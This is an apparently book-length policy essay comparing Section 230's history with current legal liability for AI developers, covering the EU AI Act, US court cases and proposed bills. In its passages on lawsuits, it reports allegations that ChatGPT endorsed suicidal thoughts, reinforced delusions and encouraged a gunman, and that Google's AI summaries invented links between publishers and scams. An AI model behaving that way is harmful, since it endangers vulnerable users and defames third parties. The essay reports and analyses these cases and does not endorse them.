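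Staffing will probably be difficult too. GAO found that the Common Criteria scheme lost about ten of its government and contract reviewers in one year, and that a replacement needed 12 to 24 months of training. CAISI has to recruit from the same small group of specialists as the companies it tests, which pay far more.

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, is legally presumed to comply. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to finish these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for most uses, largely because the standards were not ready. Because late standards can delay the law, companies that dislike the rules may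 have little reason to hurry the standards committee, and their employees make up much of its membership. The Act limits this risk by letting the Commission write its own specifications if the standards are late or inadequate.

The code of practice for general-purpose models was written faster because 13 independent experts drafted it instead of a standards committee, with comments from over a thousand participants. The Commission published it in July 2025. It requires companies with the most capable models to assess severe risks, usually to bring in outside evaluators, and to report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed, xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty. A company that does not sign still has to meet the Act's requirements, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers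 up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue. The code therefore has much stronger backing than CAISI's agreements, though regulators have hardly begun to enforce it.

Company-led work has produced useful methods, including the shared scale for rating safeguard bypasses that Anthropic began drafting with its competitors after the Fable shutdown. Companies know their own systems best, and a common scale would let outsiders compare those systems, but developers can ignore it if it doesn't suit them. Insurers might press developers to use it, as they did with standards for fire doors. But in late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, which suggests that they did not yet know how to price the risk.

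The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) proposed a different way to test products that change quickly. Independent experts would review a system's design early, the company would release it without a long examination, and organised reports of failures would then show how well the company had built it. Products would reach the market sooner, but the first customers would bear more of the risk. Incident reporting under the European code works similarly. It helps when a developer can repair flaws in a hosted model, but helps much less once the developer has published the weights.

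## The Communications Decency Act and Section 230

Lawsuits put pressure on manufacturers, much as fire losses did on the insurers behind Underwriters' Laboratories. A company that must compensate the people its product injures has a reason to make the product safer. In 1996 Congress enacted Section 230 of the Communications Act, which removed most of that pressure from online services for anything their users posted. Section 230 is now a leading precedent in the debate over who should pay when an AI model causes harm.

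### Two bulletin boards

Before 1996, American judges applied ordinary defamation law to libel on computer networks. That law treats publishers more strictly than distributors. A newspaper can be liable for a libel it prints even if its editors missed it, while a bookshop is liable only if it knew or had reason to know that a book it sold contained one.

The online service CompuServe carried a newsletter called Rumorville in a forum run by an outside firm. The newsletter's publisher uploaded each issue directly, so CompuServe's staff did not see it before it was posted. Cubby, which published a competitor called Skuttlebut, sued over statements in Rumorville. In 1991, a federal court in New York compared CompuServe to a library and dismissed the claim against it because Cubby had no evidence that CompuServe knew about the statements (Samson, *Cubby, Inc. v. CompuServe Inc*).

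Prodigy, a rival with at least two million subscribers, promoted itself as a service for families. Its software screened messages for offensive language, and its "Board Leaders" could delete posts that broke its guidelines. In October 1994 an anonymous user wrote on its "Money Talk" board that Stratton Oakmont, a Long Island brokerage, had committed fraud, and the firm sued for $200 million. In the New York Supreme Court's *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), Justice Stuart Ain ruled that Prodigy was a publisher because it had chosen "to gain the benefits of editorial control". Prodigy objected that its users posted 60,000 messages a day, too many to review by hand. Ain replied that customers who wanted a family service might pay enough to cover the extra legal risk.

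Under the two rulings, a service that removed some messages could be held liable like a newspaper, while one that removed nothing was protected like a bookshop. But Ain was a trial judge whose decision bound no other court. Stratton Oakmont dropped its suit that October and agreed not to oppose Prodigy's request that Ain overturn the ruling, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Broker drops suit against Prodigy over anonymous statements* (1995). Ain refused. In 1999 New York's highest court decided another libel case in Prodigy's favour under ordinary state law, without relying on Section 230. The anonymous user had been largely right about the brokerage, whose leaders, Jordan Belfort and Daniel Porush, pleaded guilty to fraud that year.

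### An indecency ban and its alternative

In June 1995, amid a debate in Congress over online pornography, the Senate voted 84 to 16 for Senator James Exon's plan to make it a crime to put indecent material online where children could see it. In the House, Christopher Cox, a California Republican, and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, wanted companies and parents to filter such material instead, and wrote an amendment to protect services that moderated content. Cox told the House that the government would "get out of the way", according to the radio station WFMD. The House adopted the amendment by 420 votes to 4. Negotiators then put both measures into the Communications Decency Act, part of the telecommunications law that Barlow protested against in Davos.

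The Supreme Court struck down the indecency ban in *Reno v. ACLU* in June 1997. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that the Act did not define its key terms clearly, although violators faced up to two years in prison. Most websites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age, so they would have had to withhold lawful material from adults too. A parent who emailed birth control information to a 17-year-old at college could have gone to prison. The government argued that indecent material was driving people away from the internet, and Stevens answered that its growth was phenomenal. Congress passed a narrower ban for commercial websites in 1998, but courts blocked it before anyone enforced it.

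Section 230 survived because nobody in the case had challenged it, so online services kept their new protection after the Court struck down the criminal penalties Congress had passed alongside it.

### The text and its exceptions

Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, contains two protections. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service or its users "as the publisher or speaker" of information that came from someone else. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith removes material it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the First Amendment protects that material. In *Section 230*, a Congressional Research Service report, Brannon and Holmes (2024) note that courts have applied (c)(1) to removing material as well as hosting it, so many companies do not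 have to show good faith.

Section 230 does not protect against federal criminal law, copyright and other intellectual property claims, or communications privacy laws. In 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. State law applies only where it is consistent with Section 230.

### Kenneth Zeran's telephone

On 25 April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with offensive jokes about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with it. Zeran could not change the number because he ran his business from it. AOL promised to remove the advertisement, but new ones appeared over the following days. By 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes, some of them death threats. He sued AOL for removing the messages too slowly,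 refusing to post a retraction and failing to screen out later posts.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the plaintiff argued that AOL was at least a distributor, which becomes liable once it knows about a libel. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson of the Fourth Circuit answered that distributor liability is "merely a subset, or a species, of publisher liability", so Section 230 barred it too. He added that if a complaint made a service liable, anyone who disliked a message could complain about it, and the service would find it safest to delete the message without checking whether it was libellous.

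This reading went further than was needed to undo Ain's ruling. Congress could have said only that moderating does not turn a distributor into a publisher, which would have left in place CompuServe's duty to act on what it knew. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL*, a critique from March 1998, argued that Wilkinson had gone beyond both the statute and its legislative history. But nearly every court followed him. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court reversed a lower court that had tried to revive distributor liability, and left any change to Congress. In 2020 Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the modest protection he saw in the text was "a far cry from what has prevailed in court".

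### A special rule for one industry

Section 230 includes a finding by Congress that the internet had flourished "with a minimum of government regulation", but the statute was itself a substantial intervention. Judges had been applying the same defamation law to online services as to newspapers and bookshops, and Congress replaced that law for one industry. It also overrode state law, which governs most civil wrongs, such as libel and negligence. A person libelled in a reader's letter can still sue the newspaper that printed it, but cannot sue the newspaper if the reader posts the same words as a comment on its website.

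Defenders can reply that a court award is also government action, so Section 230 reduced regulation. Wilkinson took this view, calling lawsuits over other people's messages "another form of intrusive government regulation of speech". That reasonably describes the effect on speech. But most advocates of a light touch for AI want to rely on general law instead of special AI rules. Section 230 was a special rule that displaced general law, so someone who wants a similar shield for AI developers is asking for legislation.

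### The copyright alternative

Congress handled copyright differently. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, the law that later stopped Eric Corley from posting DeCSS, also protects hosts from damages for their users' infringement, but only if they remove material promptly after a proper complaint, name an agent to receive complaints, and close the accounts of repeat infringers. If the user objects, the host must restore the material within 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues.

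| Rule | Before a complaint | After a complaint | If the host moderates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Cubby* (1991) | Not liable unless it had reason to know | Liable if it keeps the libel up | May lose this protection, as Prodigy did |
| Section 230, as *Zeran* reads it | Not liable | Not liable | Still protected |
| Copyright law since 1998 | Generally not liable | Protected if it removes the material promptly | Still protected |

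Wilkinson thought notice liability would place an "impossible burden" on online services, but the copyright notice system has run for 28 years. In February 2007 the media company Viacom sent YouTube about 100,000 complaints at once, and YouTube had removed nearly all of the videos by the next business day. Wilkinson's concern that services would remove too much was more accurate. Researchers at Berkeley and Columbia studied a sample of automated complaints sent to Google and reported in 2016 that nearly a third were of questionable validity. Libel would be harder to handle than copyright, because a host can compare two songs more easily than it can find out whether a broker is a fraud.

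### Evidence of help and harm

Some of the best evidence that limited liability helped American internet companies comes from copyright. In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that the cable company Cablevision could store recordings for its customers on its own machines without infringing copyright, which made online storage a safer business in the United States than in Europe. The Harvard economist Josh Lerner compared venture capital investment in the two places and estimated that the ruling brought American cloud companies an additional $728 million to $1.3 billion over two and a half years. A technology trade association supported the study, which did not concern Section 230. But the study compared similar industries under different rules, and most praise of Section 230 lacks such a comparison.

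A 2017 study by the consultancy NERA estimated that weakening Section 230 and the copyright safe harbors would cost the American economy $44 billion and 425,000 jobs a year. An internet industry group paid for the study, and the estimate depends heavily on assumptions about how companies would respond.

The 2018 sex trafficking exception to Section 230 shows how some platforms responded to the threat of liability. Craigslist closed its personal advertisements within days of the Senate's vote, saying it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. Many people who used the advertisements were only looking for a date. The Government Accountability Office found in 2021 that federal prosecutors had used the law's new criminal offence only once.

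Section 230 also reduced legal costs, though by less than its reputation suggests. David Ardia, a law professor, examined 184 decisions from the law's first 13 years and found that more than a third of the claims survived a Section 230 defence. Courts took nearly a year on average to rule on the defence, and a volunteer forum, unlike a large company, may not be able to pay lawyers for that long. Wyden, now a senator, says the hands-off approach helped Wikipedia and the social network Bluesky develop, according to WFMD.

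The clearest evidence of harm comes from people who complained and got no help. In 2016 Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend began impersonating him on the dating app Grindr and sending strangers to his home and workplace. By Herrick's account, more than a thousand men came, and he and others complained to Grindr about 100 times. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred his claims. Three women whom traffickers had advertised on the classified site Backpage when they were minors lost a similar appeal in 2016, despite alleging that the site designed its rules to help traffickers. A Senate investigation later found that Backpage had deleted words suggesting a child was for sale and then published the advertisements.

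No one can add up these harms, because courts make no findings of fact and award no damages in suits that Section 230 stops. Not every victim would have won without Section 230. But in these cases the company knew about a specific danger and could have acted at modest cost, a situation that distributor liability covered before *Zeran*.

### Wyden's other statute

Wyden was also a leading sponsor of the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, which replaced most state rules on unsolicited email. He told the Senate that email did not stop at state borders and that "a state-by-state patchwork of rules makes no sense". Coyne counts 22 states that had required a subject-line label such as "ADV", which made filtering easy, and 26 that had let recipients sue.

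California had passed the strictest state law, which banned unsolicited advertising by email and let recipients claim $1,000 for each message. It was never tested, because the federal Act displaced it on 1 January 2004, the day both were due to take effect. Congress let the states keep only their laws against deception. Congress also asked the Federal Trade Commission to plan a national do-not-email list, but the commission advised against one because spammers could have used it to find addresses.

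Spam kept arriving, and companies such as Google eventually filtered out most of it. Coyne reports that people still send about 160 billion spam emails a day, nearly half of all email. The state laws might not have done much better. In 2002 the European Union told its members to require advance consent, but Europeans still got spam because much of it came from countries where European law had no force. Still, the CAN-SPAM Act kept the states from finding out whether their laws would work, and Congress has never replaced it.

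### Who writes a chatbot's answer

Section 230 protects a service from liability only for information that someone else provided. The statute defines a provider of information as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of it. When a chatbot makes a false accusation that appears in no source, it is hard to identify a creator other than the developer.

A developer could argue that Section 230 applies because other people wrote the training data and the user wrote the prompt. The statute also covers software that can "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which seems to include summarizing. In 2016 the Sixth Circuit used Section 230 to protect Google when a search preview ran a man's name together with the words "indecency with a child" from the case listed before his. But Google's software had only shortened a page that someone else had published, while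 a language model composes new sentences. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that a model that writes poetry or polemics does more than pick, choose or digest. Cox and Wyden have said that their law does not cover generative AI.

A Munich court has reached a similar result under German law. According to Techdirt, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, falsely linked two publishers to scams by confusing them with other companies. None of the sources Google cited made that connection. The court treated the summaries as Google's own content and temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims.

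American judges may apply Section 230 to some AI outputs and not others. A company has a fair claim to immunity when its model accurately quotes a web page, and may have one when the model corrects the spelling of a libel that a user typed, but it has almost no claim when the model invents the libel. AI companies have shown little confidence in the defence, since neither OpenAI in the *Walters* libel case nor Character Technologies in the *Garcia* case relied on it in its motion to dismiss.

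Most plaintiffs avoid the question by suing over design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* explains that they object to chatbots' human-like manner, lasting memory and efforts to keep users talking, which they say are the company's own choices rather than information. Plaintiffs first used this argument against social media companies. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. Later a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and Google had harmed a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta responded in June 2026 that she was addicted to other people's posts, not to its platform. A chatbot company cannot easily make that argument, because a chatbot's replies are not posts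 by other people.

### The suits against OpenAI

The *Garcia* settlement in January 2026 ended the best-known case against Character Technologies, and OpenAI has since become the main defendant. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The company denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Other families also sued. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve cases in February 2026. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave users information about harming themselves.

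In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) count 13 new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026. Eight came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, and Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly allege that OpenAI falsely told the public, especially parents, that its products were safe. Section 230 offers little protection against that charge because the company made those statements itself. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa added a claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

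The litigation group Tech Justice Law and its partners brought four of the private suits. In one, the plaintiffs' lawyers allege that Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT (Tech Justice Law, 2026). The group expected the new cases to join the coordinated ones.

Several Florida cases concern whether a developer is liable for what a user does to other people. In one, a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit in September 2026, arguing that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that in October the widow of a man killed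 in the attack told a federal court that the First Amendment did not protect OpenAI.

OpenAI's arguments about knowledge and duty come from ordinary negligence law, which already protects companies from much of what a broad immunity would cover. A plaintiff has to prove that the company owed a duty of care and caused the injury by breaching it. Causation is especially hard to prove after a suicide. Mondaq also reports that a federal court in New York dismissed claims about addictive design because the state's product liability law requires a physical injury.

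### What lawsuits can reach

The four questions have different answers for a chatbot developer than for a service like AOL. Section 230 governed legal responsibility for other people's messages. AOL had millions of authors it did not employ and could not train, so it could deal with their messages only one by one. A developer trains the system that writes every reply, and one improvement can change millions of conversations. Wilkinson's reason for protecting AOL, that nobody could screen so many messages, is much weaker for a developer.

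Courts have much more leverage over a company such as OpenAI, which has money, customers and offices within their reach, than over a foreign laboratory that publishes its weights. Heavy liability could push some users towards models that nobody supervises, just as AOL saw more spam arrive from abroad after the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003. Most users would probably stay with hosted services, though, because they are convenient.

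The suits have already coincided with product changes. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after the Raines sued, and Character Technologies barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November. Regulators and legislators were also pressing both companies, so the lawsuits were not the only pressure for change.

Liability may harm users with legitimate needs. Wilkinson expected online companies that feared liability to delete lawful messages, and AI developers with the same fear would probably make their models refuse questions about medicines, self-harm or violent history. Someone who asks a chatbot for help late at night because no one else is awake could be worse off with a refusal than with an imperfect answer.

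### Shields, new duties and the states

Legislators have proposed both more and less legal protection for AI developers. In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act, which would protect developers from civil suits over errors by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's design and limits, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly. A California bill that year, which did not pass, would have helped developers defend themselves in court if an approved private body had certified their safety practices. Both bills resemble the copyright rules of 1998 more than Section 230 because companies would have to meet conditions to be protected.

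Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill in 2023 stating that Section 230 does not cover generative AI. Senator Ted Cruz blocked a quick vote on it. In September 2025, Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI developers in federal court under product liability rules. California passed a law that year that stops developers and users of AI from arguing in court that the system caused the harm on its own. It also passed a law letting people sue if they are harmed by a companion chatbot that breaks the law's safety rules.

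The Trump administration and its allies want to override state laws like these. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI regulations as part of a budget bill. Cruz wrote a Senate version that tied the ban to federal broadband money, but on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to add similar language to that year's defence bill also failed. In December President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a Justice Department team to sue states over their AI laws and, as Coyne describes, made some broadband grants depend on a state's AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so the effect depends on the courts and on how much a state wants the money.

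In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to set a national standard and to bar states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. The second request comes close to Section 230's central idea, that the person who misuses a service should answer for it, not the company that provides it. In November supporters were still urging Congress to act, while the nine state suits against OpenAI went ahead under existing state laws.

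The companies have a reasonable complaint about conflicting rules. A developer trains one model for the whole country and would struggle to follow 50 sets of requirements about how to train it. The complaint is weaker for laws about fraud, children or injuries, because companies in other industries already follow such laws state by state. CAN-SPAM at least replaced the state rules it displaced with a federal one. The 2025 ban would have cancelled many state AI laws without a federal replacement, although it would have spared many laws that apply to everyone.

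### Immunity first or liability first

The case for early immunity is that nobody in 1996 could have listed the services that would need protection, and that a few large verdicts might have frightened investors away before anyone learned what the web was good for. Legislators know as little now about what AI models will be doing in ten years. A clear rule also helps small companies more than large ones, since the cost of a lawsuit can ruin a start-up even if it would have won.

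Section 230 has been very hard to change, however. Congress has narrowed its protection only once in 30 years. Brannon and Holmes describe bills that would repeal it, attach conditions to it or add exceptions. These bills have conflicting aims, since some legislators want companies to remove more content and others want them to remove less. Companies that built their businesses around the rule defend it, and so do civil-liberties groups, which fear for their members' speech.

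Judges have changed Section 230 instead, and companies have lost much of the certainty that justified it. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not a right to avoid being sued. A company that loses an early motion therefore usually cannot appeal until the case ends. Cope (2026) warns in an EFF post, *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, that this will make such suits long and expensive for both large and small services. Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt's *section 230* coverage that the law's main value had been to end baseless cases early.

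Early liability is easier to correct than early immunity. Courts develop it case by case, and a legislature that dislikes the result can limit it, as Congress did nine months after the Prodigy ruling. A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over internal documents, so the public learns what the company knew about a danger. But trials are slow, juries in different states may disagree, and lawsuits can't repair the largest harms. A company that helped cause a catastrophe could pay out no more than it and its insurers had. Congress faced that problem with nuclear power in 1957 and required plant operators to carry insurance while capping their total liability.

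The comparison favours leaving developers liable for their own models' output while the technology is young, because they have more control over that output than AOL had over its users' messages. If Congress decides that some protection is necessary, it could attach conditions, as the 1998 copyright law did, or set an expiry date. An expiry date would not guarantee a serious review. In 1998 Congress banned new taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban and made it permanent in 2016. But each extension required a vote, which Section 230 has never needed to stay in force.
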